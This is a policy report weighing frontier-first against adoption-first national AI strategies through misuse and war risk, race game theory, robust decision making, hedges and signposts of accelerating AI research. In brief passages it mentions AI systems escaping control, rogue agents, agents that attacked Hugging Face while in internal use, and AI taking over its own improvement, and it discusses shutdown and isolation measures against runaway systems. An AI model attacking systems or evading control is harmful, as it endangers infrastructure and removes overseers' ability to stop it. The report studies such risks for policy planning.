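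The risk of catastrophe grows with the number of organizations that hold a dangerous model, even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose each organization with an unrestricted copy has a 0.1 percent chance each year of misusing it or letting a criminal do so. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of n organizations does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10 percent with 100 organizations and 63 percent with 1,000. Checking buyers reduces the chance for each one, but a developer can't check who gets a model that anyone can download.

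Keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse either. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that several actors had used Claude for activities including weapons development, cyber operations and fraud. Anthropic could investigate these users and cut them off because Claude ran on servers it controlled, which it could not have done if they had been running downloaded copies.

Adoption-first greatly raises the risk of misuse if AI advances quickly, because AI could go from harmless to dangerous before defenders had prepared for the previous model. If it advances slowly, the increase is smaller, because hospitals, software companies and governments have time to use similar AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

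Putting the frontier first reduces misuse mainly by letting fewer people use the strongest models. This helps most if AI advances quickly, because even a short delay then keeps much greater abilities from attackers, as long as nobody steals the model. It helps only slightly if AI advances slowly, since open-weight models have recently matched the leading models' hacking abilities within months.

Racing can also make dangerous abilities appear sooner. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that faster progress by the leader often speeds up its competitors, who learn from it. Suppose that without a race, a dangerous ability would appear in July 2028 and reach open-weight models six months later, in January 2029. If a race produces it in January 2028 and tighter secrecy lengthens the delay to nine months, it reaches open-weight models in October 2028. Criminals then get the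 ability three months earlier, despite the added secrecy.

Wide use helps developers control AI by exposing rare faults. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, a test of 100,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while ten million uses by customers will almost certainly reveal it. When progress is slow, developers can learn from such faults while the systems are still weak, so adoption-first lowers the risk of losing control. If the model is open-weight, however, they can fix the next version but not the copies people already have.

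If AI advances quickly, it is unclear whether putting adoption first raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. An adoption-first government puts less pressure on its labs to hurry, but a less careful rival may build the most dangerous systems first. Customers' experience with one model may reveal little about a much more capable successor released weeks later. If AI already runs power grids and company networks by then, a system that escapes control has more to exploit. Customers also cannot find faults that appear inside a lab before release, as some did in 2026.

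### War and concentrated power

Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on questions including whether AGI will upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. Racing for the frontier is the greater danger in the first case, while spreading AI worldwide needs more care in the second.

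A frontier-first strategy raises the risk of war most when AI advances quickly. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country facing a superweapon might decide that a preemptive strike, possibly nuclear, offered better odds than waiting. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China and finds that both would choose sabotage in a single-round game, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. Adding destabilizing new weapons or the option of a first strike to the model makes the rivalry worse.

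In a slow world, neither country has much reason to expect sudden defeat, so frontier-first raises the risk of war only slightly. It can do so through the security dilemma, in which one country takes a defensive measure, the other sees it as a threat, and its response makes both less secure. Chip controls can have this effect even if Washington intends only to protect its lead.

Selling AI provokes a rival less than seeking dominance does. But if AI then advances quickly, an adoption-first government may fall behind, and fear could drive it to sabotage or a late, reckless race. An adoption-first strategy therefore still raises the risk of war slightly when progress is fast. When progress is slow, it lowers the risk slightly, because countries that can buy or copy useful AI have less to lose from coming second.

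This benefit is small because armed forces adopt AI too. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Competition could push commanders to let machines make more decisions before they know which ones machines make badly, and an accident could start a war that neither government wanted.

Power can also become concentrated without a war. In a January 2026 essay described by Quartz, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates, and doubts that existing institutions are mature enough for such power. The risk is greatest when a frontier-first project succeeds in a fast world, because a few people would control the systems before legislatures or courts could respond. A secret national project would leave even fewer people able to object.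 In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI that powerful, so concentrated power may turn into loss of control.

In a slow world, frontier-first concentrates power only slightly, because competitors catch up and limit what any leader can do. Adoption-first disperses power in a slow world if customers can change suppliers. But if every ministry and hospital in a country depends on one foreign company, wide adoption gives that company more power. In a fast world, adoption-first does little to disperse power, because customers with last year's model can't restrain the owner of a far better one.

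### Is there a race to win?

Arbel and Tokson think the idea of a race is mistaken. Unlike the space race, which ended with a landing on the Moon, competition in AI has no end point. A lead brings marginal and temporary benefits, because knowledge leaks and users can switch between products. A country could win permanently only by conquering or disabling its rival, which they consider a catastrophe. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but would weigh its benefits against its drawbacks, as governments do for medicines, chemicals and cars.

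The case for spreading AI worldwide is strong if AI progress is slow. If progress is fast, the case depends on the claim that diminishing returns will stop AI from improving itself at an accelerating pace, and historical estimates of r are too uncertain to settle that. A separate objection to racing toward superintelligence is that nobody knows how to align it reliably. This objection holds even if the first country to build superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage, but a government would still have to decide what to do if its rival races anyway.

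Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when two countries have reason to hold back. Each chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates, because a disaster would not stop at a border. A country that accelerates alone gains:

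(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

For example, if A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.2 × 80 = 16 before subtracting the cost c. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of restraint would probably fail. If c is 25, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so restraint is stable. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too, because holding back would no longer avoid the shared cost.

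Adoption affects this calculation through B. If B rose from 20 to 60 because the loser could count on using the winner's AI, the advantage of accelerating would fall to 8, and even a cost of 10 would make restraint stable. But Washington would have to promise that access to its rival, the customer it trusts least.

Timelines matter as well. In a version of the game that continues until AGI arrives, let h be the chance of its arriving in any year. Restraint is then stable if:

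h / (1 − h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < yearly gain from restraint

With the original payoffs and a cost of 10, restraint has to bring at least 0.7 more per year than accelerating if h is 10 percent, and at least 6 more if h is 50 percent. A long timeline makes cooperation easier here because it leaves more years to enjoy the benefits of restraint. It can make cooperation harder if accelerating earns more in the meantime, as it may for companies that sell the newest models. With a cost of 26, a yearly profit of just over 1 from accelerating would break the agreement if h is 10 percent, but it would take a profit of more than 10 if h is 50 percent.

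*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more bleakly, that a large prize for the winner makes players race however great the shared catastrophe would be. This conflicts with RAND's result less than it seems to, because Abraham and colleagues also find that a country accelerates when it expects its rival to. They conclude that cooperation needs a shared view of the danger and a way for each country to verify what the other is doing. Their model assumes that both countries judge the risks and rewards alike, which is a strong assumption to make about Washington and Beijing.

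A close race makes an agreement more valuable. An essay in Lawfare argues that two evenly matched powers should declare a truce, since reaching transformative AI at about the same time would preserve the balance of power. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this, because a leader with almost no lead can take almost no safety precautions without losing that lead. But in such a close race, a small amount of cheating could decide the winner, so the truce would need especially good verification.

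### Agreements since September

In September 2026, six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his proposal that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. If evaluators could report honestly on several labs, each lab would have less reason to suspect the others of cutting corners.

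The United States and China agreed in the same month to hold regular talks, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and said the next exchange would take place in or by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that they also intended to share good practice in testing new models before release, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026) from the news agency Report.

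Later that month, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A channel for discussing AI incidents could reduce the risk of war by keeping either country from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it would do little about the speed of development.

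In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law that includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, measures to pace frontier development, and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thinks a complete stop to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. The agreements with China, as publicly described, give neither government a way to check whether the other's labs are accelerating.

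## Strategies that hold up whichever forecast proves right

U.S. officials can't see how fast Chinese labs are moving, and forecasters disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive. The break-even formula requires a probability for the fast world, so officials who disagree about that probability may never agree on a strategy. Researchers at RAND developed a method for such cases called robust decision making. It looks for a strategy that does acceptably in every plausible future, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

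### Starting from the plan instead of the forecast

Analysts usually make a best estimate of the future and recommend the best action for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, say this works when the estimate is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise people argue over the estimate and decide nothing, or they trust it and adopt a plan that fails when the estimate proves wrong. Robust decision making is meant for deep uncertainty, in which decision makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or how actions lead to results.

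The method works backward from a plan to the conditions under which it would fail. Officials and analysts first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties, and choose a candidate plan, often the current one. They then use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and identify those under which it fails. Finally, they look for changes that would fix the plan, weigh the drawbacks of those changes, and test again.

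In 2007 RAND tested a Southern California water agency's long-range plan, which ignored climate change, against 200 simulated futures. The plan failed in about 120 of them, where failure meant costing at least 20 percent more than expected. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only when they occurred together: less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. RAND then kept the plan's first steps but added a check of supply against demand every five years, with further action if the gap grew too large. This reduced the failures to about 30. A few early additions to recycling and water storage reduced them to 25.

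The method can also expose an assumption that decides the answer. When Congress debated renewing federal terrorism insurance in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the federal insurance saved taxpayers money under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay.

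The earlier payoffs are enough for a small version of this search for AI. A strategy's regret in a given future is how much less it yields than the best strategy for that future. Suppose a strategy fails if its regret is above 30. Frontier-first fails in the slow world, where it yields 20 and adoption-first yields 60. Adoption-first fails in the fast world if the leader can keep its lead, because it yields 10 and frontier-first yields 70. If rivals soon copy the lead, frontier-first yields only 25, and the regret of adoption-first falls to 15. So adoption-first, like the water plan, fails only under a combination of conditions, in this case a fast takeoff and a lead that is hard to copy, and repairs should concentrate on that combination.

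*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes testing AI policies in this way against thousands of scenarios instead of the one to three most likely. This would help find hidden assumptions. But the water agency had a model of how its system worked, and nobody has a comparable model of competition over AI. A count of failures in 10,000 simulated AI futures would depend heavily on which futures the modelers chose to include.

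### What a hedge has to yield

A hedge is a mixed strategy that falls short of the best result under each forecast but avoids the worst. The table adds two invented hedges to the original payoffs.

| Strategy | Payoff in slow world | Payoff in fast world | Regret in slow world | Regret in fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption-first | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Frontier-first | 20 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
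| Good hedge | 50 | 55 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Poor hedge | 35 | 35 | 25 | 35 | 35 |

If p is again the probability of the fast world, the good hedge has an expected payoff of 50(1 − p) + 55p = 50 + 5p. It beats adoption-first when:

50 + 5p > 60 − 50p, so p > 10/55 ≈ 0.18

It beats frontier-first when:

50 + 5p > 20 + 50p, so p < 30/45 ≈ 0.67

Two officials who put the chance of a fast world at 25 and 60 percent would disagree about which pure strategy is better, but both should choose this hedge.

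The poor hedge also has a smaller largest regret than either pure strategy. Yet it always yields 35, while the better of the two pure strategies yields at least 40 on average whatever the probability. An official with any definite forecast should therefore reject it. The two pure strategies are equal at p = 0.4, where each yields 40, so a hedge that yields a in the slow world and b in the fast one is worth considering only if:

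0.6a + 0.4b > 40

The good hedge scores 52 on this test and the poor one 35, so a government has to know how much it would lose with a particular hedge under each forecast before it can call that hedge prudent.

The minimax-regret criterion selects the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a strategy's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice across all possible states of the world. The criterion requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when experts disagree, but it can give odd results. Suppose the good hedge is unavailable and someone proposes a crash program that yields 0 in the slow world and 80 in the fast one. The poor hedge's largest regret rises from 35 to 45, while that of frontier-first stays at 40. Adding the program therefore moves frontier-first ahead of the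 poor hedge, even though the program itself would never be selected under the criterion.

Officials can still make some use of probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 different models. Within each model, it averages over uncertain values, weighted by their probability. It then ranks policies by their largest regret across the models, which have no agreed probabilities. A government could similarly average the forecasts of people who think present methods will lead to transformative AI, separately average those of people who think it needs new ideas, and then look for a strategy with little regret under either view.

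Regret also leaves out disasters that no available strategy would prevent, because if every strategy yields zero after a catastrophe, none has any regret. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make avoiding strategic disaster a goal in itself. They would protect the country on the way to advanced AI and keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it.

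### A base case and a worst case

Sullivan and Feldman give more practical advice, though it still begins with a forecast. They advise officials to choose as a base case whichever of the eight worlds they think most likely, and to ask whether each policy makes sense in it. Officials should then find ways to avoid or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even those they think unlikely. Finally, they should hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

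An adoption-first government might expect a slow world in which copying is easy, and treat a fast world in which China gains a lasting lead as the worst case. It would keep promoting exports but avoid promises that would stop it from moving chips to its own labs. A frontier-first government would keep its research going while making sure its industry could survive a long period of ordinary progress.

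This advice is easier to follow than a full robustness analysis, since officials already work from assumptions about the future. But a biased base case affects all the planning that follows. An administration that wants to sell chips can choose as its base case a world in which sales are harmless, and treat the others as minor exceptions. Sullivan and Feldman propose having the National Security Council test policies against the other worlds and keeping a plan ready for each of the eight. That helps only if someone involved has the knowledge and standing to object.

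### Measures that could make up a hedge

A measure can belong in a hedge even if it is more useful in one world than in the other. If it costs c in both worlds and brings a benefit b only in the fast world, it is worth adopting when p × b > c, where p is the probability of the fast world.

Securing model weights is one such measure, because a protected lead is worth most in the fast world. Suppose theft is the only way to copy the leader, and better security lowers the chance of a successful theft from 50 to 20 percent. If frontier-first pays off 70 when the lead holds and 25 when it doesn't, better security raises its average payoff in the fast world from 47.5 to 61. If security also lowers the payoff by 2 in either world because it slows researchers down, it is worth having when the fast world is more than about 15 percent likely. In the slow world it mainly protects a few months of sales.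 It does nothing against distillation or a rival that discovers the same method independently.

If AI progresses slowly, a new power plant is useful even if AI disappoints, because factories and homes can use the electricity. Sullivan and Feldman count energy among the foundations that matter in most of their scenarios. But a new plant would come too late for a fast takeoff in 2028. A plant that serves a single remote data center is also a poor hedge, since nobody else may be able to use its power if demand for AI falls.

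Domestic adoption helps most in the slow world, where productivity gains have time to accumulate. The training programs and advice for small firms that Ding proposes divert few resources from research. In the fast world, they help mainly by bringing the labs revenue and preparing workers to use new systems. But wide adoption also gives a faulty or hostile AI more to damage. Subsidies for heavy everyday use could also fail as a hedge by committing chips to customers just when the labs need them most.

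Government expertise is cheaper and keeps its value under almost any forecast. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a new method, Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking AI capabilities, creating forums for international coordination and hiring people who can test AI systems. If AI advances slowly, these experts can help agencies avoid buying systems that don't work. If it advances quickly, they can tell ministers what a lab has built, provided the lab lets them examine it before release. In either case, their work helps only if officials have the power to act on it.

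Exercises build some of this readiness quickly. Rich Girven of RAND reports that his team ran 52 two-hour crisis exercises in a year, using nine scenarios, including cyberattacks, economic disruption and rogue AI agents. Officials who take part can find out which powers and plans they lack without first agreeing on when AGI will arrive. But a two-hour game is weak evidence of how they would perform in a crisis lasting months.

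### Exports that a government can take back

Reversible export terms let a government allow AI exports while progress is slow and stop them if it speeds up. The government can give licenses an end date, approve deliveries in stages or keep the right to withdraw access to the newest models. Such terms put off some buyers, and they work badly for chips that have already been delivered.

Cloud access goes further than an expiring license. If an ally rents computing power from an American company instead of owning the chips, the company can move that capacity to other work. Suppose selling a group of chips to an ally is worth 10 in the slow world but costs 30 in the fast one. Renting them out is worth only 7 in the slow world, because the ally would pay more for control, but costs 5 in the fast one:

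Selling: 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

Renting: 7(1 − p) − 5p = 7 − 12p

Renting is better than selling once the fast world is more than about 11 percent likely. Above 25 percent, selling is worse than doing nothing, but renting remains worthwhile up to about 58 percent. Between 25 and about 58 percent, Washington would have to refuse the sale but could still give its ally access to AI by renting.

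This arrangement fits Sullivan and Feldman's advice for a world where progress is limited, copying is hard and China is not racing. They would offer partners models, data and infrastructure while keeping the critical parts at home. It fails if the ally insists on independence and turns to another supplier. It also gives less protection when the rented chips are in the ally's territory, where its government could seize them, or when long contracts stop the American company from moving capacity home.

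### Resilience as a source of advantage

Defenses against cyberattacks and disease come closest to being useful under every forecast. Hospitals face criminal hackers and natural epidemics whatever happens with AI, and a fast takeoff could make hacking and biological weapons much more dangerous. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader case for resilience, meaning a country's ability to withstand and recover from AI accidents and misuse.

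Jackson's paper, which RAND published in July, builds on Ding's distinction between a sprint and a marathon. Jackson argues that reaching advanced AI first brings benefits over time rather than all at once, along with continuing harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. In his view, the country that accumulates the largest net benefit does best in the long run. He notes that the American and Chinese AI strategies both mention risks, but neither treats managing them well as a source of national advantage.

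Jackson describes four futures between extreme abundance and extinction. In the first, AI brings a large net benefit and accidents are mostly small and local. In the second, the costs are almost as large as the benefits. In the third, the costs slightly exceed the benefits. In the fourth, the costs are far greater than the benefits, damage spreads from country to country, and a firm or state without protection might not survive.

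Jackson illustrates the two middle futures with a runner-up that gets advanced AI later but has 5 percent lower costs. In the second future, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the third, it earns a small net benefit while the winner keeps losing. Jackson's curves are hypothetical, so the table below uses invented numbers to test how much the result depends on the size of the costs. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI, and the runner-up starts three years after the winner.

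| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Time until the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 243 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | At once, since waiting cost it nothing |

A 5 percent advantage therefore matters a lot when AI does nearly as much harm as good, and hardly at all when the harm is small. Jackson considers the harm from AI incidents so far relatively modest, so today's evidence is closer to the top of the table. Larger differences in resilience would matter at lower levels of harm, and so would the debts a winner has to repay for its research. But his comparison leaves out futures in which the winner gains a massive and lasting advantage. In such a future, resilience can limit the damage to a country that comes second, but it can't guarantee that the country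 will win later.

These measures work whether or not the runner-up overtakes the leader. Firms can limit how many actions an AI agent takes in an hour, restrict what it can reach and keep a way to shut it down. Power companies can preserve manual controls, and data centers can prepare to isolate one customer's runaway system without switching off the whole site. Jackson points out that most of these steps work even if no one has yet established who or what caused an incident. That is valuable if takeoff is fast, because an investigation might take longer than the attack.

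A company that invests in resilience can still be harmed by a careless supplier, so it may decide that protecting itself isn't worth the expense. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers who found the same problem in critical infrastructure recommended that businesses cooperate. Governments may also have to set minimum standards or share the cost. Even then, resilience alone wouldn't win foreign customers, and keeping manual fallbacks gives up some of the efficiency that organizations adopted AI to gain.

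### The case against hedging

A government that pursues both strategies at once may fail at both. Suppose it splits its budget equally between them, and each half produces half of that strategy's payoff. The total is 40 in either world, which matches the expected payoff of each pure strategy at p = 0.4 and is lower than that of the better one at every other probability. The actual total could be even lower, because a lab with half the chips it needs may finish second and earn far less than half the payoff, and a half-funded export program may lose its customers to a supplier that offers better loans.

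A hedge works only if its parts help whichever forecast proves right or leave the government free to change course. Lab security, testing and cyber defense largely meet that condition, but building half a frontier cluster while financing half a worldwide export campaign does not.

A second problem is that money and chips are limited, and small losses add up. Seven measures that each lower the payoff in a slow world by 2 would together lower it by 14, more than the 10 that the good hedge gives up. Officials rarely see the total, since different agencies pay for different measures and each can describe its own as cheap insurance. Sarma and colleagues warn that fear of being unprepared can justify almost any amount of precaution. The harms of too much precaution, such as rules that favor large companies or research that nobody pursues, are harder to see than a disaster.

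Very short timelines are the most serious difficulty. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the earliest credible forecasts are right. Suppose half of the good hedge consists of power plants, training programs and new institutions that have produced nothing when the fast world arrives. If the hedge's payoff in that world falls from 55 to 25, it scores 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40 on the earlier test and no longer beats both pure strategies at any probability. If the payoff falls below 25, the hedge is always worse than the better pure strategy.

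The water agency could review its plan every five years and still correct it, but a government may not have time to correct its AI strategy. If it takes seriously the possibility that transformative AI could arrive as early as 2028, it should start with the measures it can carry out quickly: better security at the labs, export terms it can change, repairs to vulnerable computer systems and exercises for the officials who would have to act. It can still build power plants and train engineers, but it should treat this work as preparation for transformative AI arriving later or more slowly.

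## What evidence should move a government from one strategy to the other

A government that starts with measures it can change also has to decide what would make it change them. A signpost is an observable fact, chosen in advance, that should change the odds a government gives to each future, and so its strategy. Sullivan and Feldman would have the intelligence agencies watch for signposts by tracking the pace of progress at the frontier, how fast rivals reproduce new abilities, and shifts in Chinese investment, then update the odds of each of the eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman don't say how large a change should count.

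### What makes a good signpost

A good signpost is much more likely to appear in one future than in the other. A record benchmark score fails this test, because AI companies would set records whether progress was fast or slow. A signpost should also be visible early. A jump in national productivity would be excellent evidence that AI had transformed the economy, but it would come after the important decisions. A signpost has to be hard to manipulate, since labs, chipmakers and foreign governments all have reasons to want a particular result. And officials should decide in advance what action it would trigger, or they may explain it away when it is inconvenient.

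Suppose officials give the fast world a 25 percent chance and then observe something four times as likely there as in the slow world. If they write the probability as odds, the update is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence in the fast world / chance of it in the slow world)

(25/75) × 4 = 4/3, so p = 4/7 ≈ 57 percent

With the original payoffs, the break-even point is 40 percent, so these officials should move from adoption-first to frontier-first. Evidence only twice as likely in the fast world as in the slow one would have brought them exactly to 40 percent. An official who started at 10 percent would need evidence six times as likely to reach that point.

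Manipulation can remove most of a signpost's value. If a reading has an 80 percent chance of appearing in the fast world and a 20 percent chance in the slow one, officials who thought the fast world was 25 percent likely should raise their estimate to 57 percent when they see it. If labs that want to impress investors can raise the chance of that reading in the slow world to 60 percent, officials should raise their estimate only to 31 percent.

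Counting the same evidence several times has the opposite effect. METR's finding about Anthropic, the forecasts that changed because of it and Anthropic's statements rest largely on the same data. Suppose a government gives a hypothesis a 25 percent chance of being true, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Three independent pieces of such evidence would raise the probability to 96 percent, but one piece reported three times should raise it only to 57 percent.

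Changing strategy is also expensive because it leaves canceled contracts and half-built projects. If a switch reduces the payoff by 5 points, a government should move to frontier-first only when the fast world is more than 45 percent likely, and move back only when it is less than 35 percent likely. The gap between these thresholds keeps the government from reversing course every time a new AI model is released.

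### Signposts for the forecasts and for rivals

A few thresholds already exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, includes a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this means progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or if more than half of AI research is automated. They also treat how deeply AI is adopted, and how that affects productivity, as evidence about diffusion.

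The other thresholds in the table, including how long a reading should last, are this report's own proposals. They are round numbers that a government should adjust.

| Forecast | Measure and who produces it | Favors frontier-first | Favors adoption-first | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Length of software project AI can finish alone; METR and the labs | Several weeks | No growth for a year on tests that are still hard enough | Long tests are slow and costly to build |
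| Timeline and takeoff | Share of AI research automated; the labs | More than half | Below a quarter for two years | No agreed way to count research tasks |
| Takeoff | Acceleration of research caused by AI; the labs, checked by METR | Twofold, sustained for six months | Below 1.3-fold for a year | The result depends heavily on the method |
| Takeoff | Gap between internal and public models; the labs and evaluators inside them | More than six months of progress, and growing | Less than two months, and steady | Mostly secret, and safety delays also widen it |
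| Catching up | Open-weight lag; Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI | More than 12 months on private tests | Less than 3 months on private tests | Omits models that outsiders can't test |
| Diffusion | Firms' use of AI; the Census Bureau | Half of firms within a year, without government help | Slow growth, but clearly faster among firms that get training | Does not measure how much each firm uses AI |
| Rivals | Chinese chip output; intelligence agencies and industry analysts | Below a tenth of American supply | Above a third of American supply | More chips also make a Chinese bid for the frontier possible |
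| Rivals | Large Chinese training runs; intelligence agencies and Epoch AI | One run as large as the leading American ones | No such run for two years, with most compute serving customers | A secret project could use existing data centers |

Low Chinese chip output favors racing for the frontier and high output favors spreading AI worldwide, though this may seem backwards. If China makes few advanced chips, export controls can help preserve an American lead, so there is more to gain from building one. If it makes many, the controls lose much of their effect and China has chips to sell abroad, which makes winning customers more urgent. But if Beijing puts those chips into one large training run, the last row of the table should outweigh the one above it.

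The diffusion row is mainly a guide to how useful government help would be at home, and a weak guide to military danger.

A single measurement shouldn't change every policy at once. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has demonstrated it can do, base help for workers on observed changes in jobs and pay, and support research continuously. A twofold acceleration is therefore a good reason to tighten lab security, but not to cancel training for small firms.

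### A threshold that may already have been crossed

Even when a threshold is published, it can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed it. In August 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said its models had not reached the twofold threshold. In early November, the company said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

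METR's overall estimate was close to twofold, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other labs' models. A government concerned with the whole American industry might reasonably give the 1.4 figure more weight than Anthropic does.

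Whether the threshold has been met also depends on its wording and baseline. Anthropic's rule requires that the total pace of progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. A stricter rule requiring AI alone to double the pace would not yet be met, since METR estimates that AI has increased it by a factor of about 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so using those years as the baseline would make the recent acceleration look larger.

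80,000 Hours reports that by the time Anthropic reaches its threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. These precautions are sensible, but they commit only one company and leave open what a government should do about exports or public spending.

Four to one may also overstate how strongly a twofold acceleration favors the fast world, because AI assistants could double the pace of research once and then run into diminishing returns. A second doubling, especially with little growth in chips or staff, would be much better evidence that the loop was sustaining itself.

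### Why the evidence may come late

The labs produce most of the evidence about themselves. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed differs from a company's. A lab may also gain from a high estimate if it is preparing to sell shares, or prefer a low one if it fears regulation.

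*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and recommends using them together because each has weaknesses. Two of them are the share of research spending that goes to compute and how a lab divides its compute among different kinds of work. If AI were replacing researchers, spending should shift from salaries to compute, and more chips should run AI workers inside the lab. Financial records are harder to exaggerate than opinions, but rising chip prices could also shift spending toward compute.

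The most telling evidence may also be secret. Anthropic said it redacted information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is fair, but the redactions leave the public and most officials relying on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of these between July and October.

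Tests of finished models come too late for similar reasons. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal use at the time.

Trends also take time to recognize. Anthropic's benchmark scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and METR published its findings about 13 months later, in November 2026. In a fast takeoff, a delay like that would be disastrous. If research sped up tenfold, even a quarterly report would cover two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

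Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that change policy automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold. AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials can't fully anticipate what reaching a threshold will mean or which response will suit the circumstances.

Another objection is that many alarms would be false. If an alarm has an 80 percent chance of going off in a fast world and a 20 percent chance in a slow one, and the chance of a fast world is 25 percent, then 43 percent of alarms would come in the slow world. But if officials wait until everyone agrees, they may lose the few weeks they have. A compromise would be to make only a temporary response automatic. For example, if outside evaluators confirmed a twofold acceleration, the government could automatically suspend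 new licenses for the largest chip exports for 60 days, during which officials would have to decide whether to extend the suspension. They would also need to prepare plans and legal powers in advance, as Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

How much evidence a government should need before acting depends on how easily it can reverse the action. Exported chips and released weights are hard or impossible to recall, while a delayed chip sale can usually go ahead later, with some loss.

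Take the earlier example of a chip sale that is worth 10 in the slow world and costs 30 in the fast one. Suppose that waiting a year reduces its value in the slow world to 8, because some customers go elsewhere. During that year officials watch for the signpost with an 80 percent chance of appearing in the fast world and a 20 percent chance in the slow one, and they sell only if it doesn't appear:

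Sell now: 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p

Wait: 0.8 × 8(1 − p) − 0.2 × 30p = 6.4 − 12.4p

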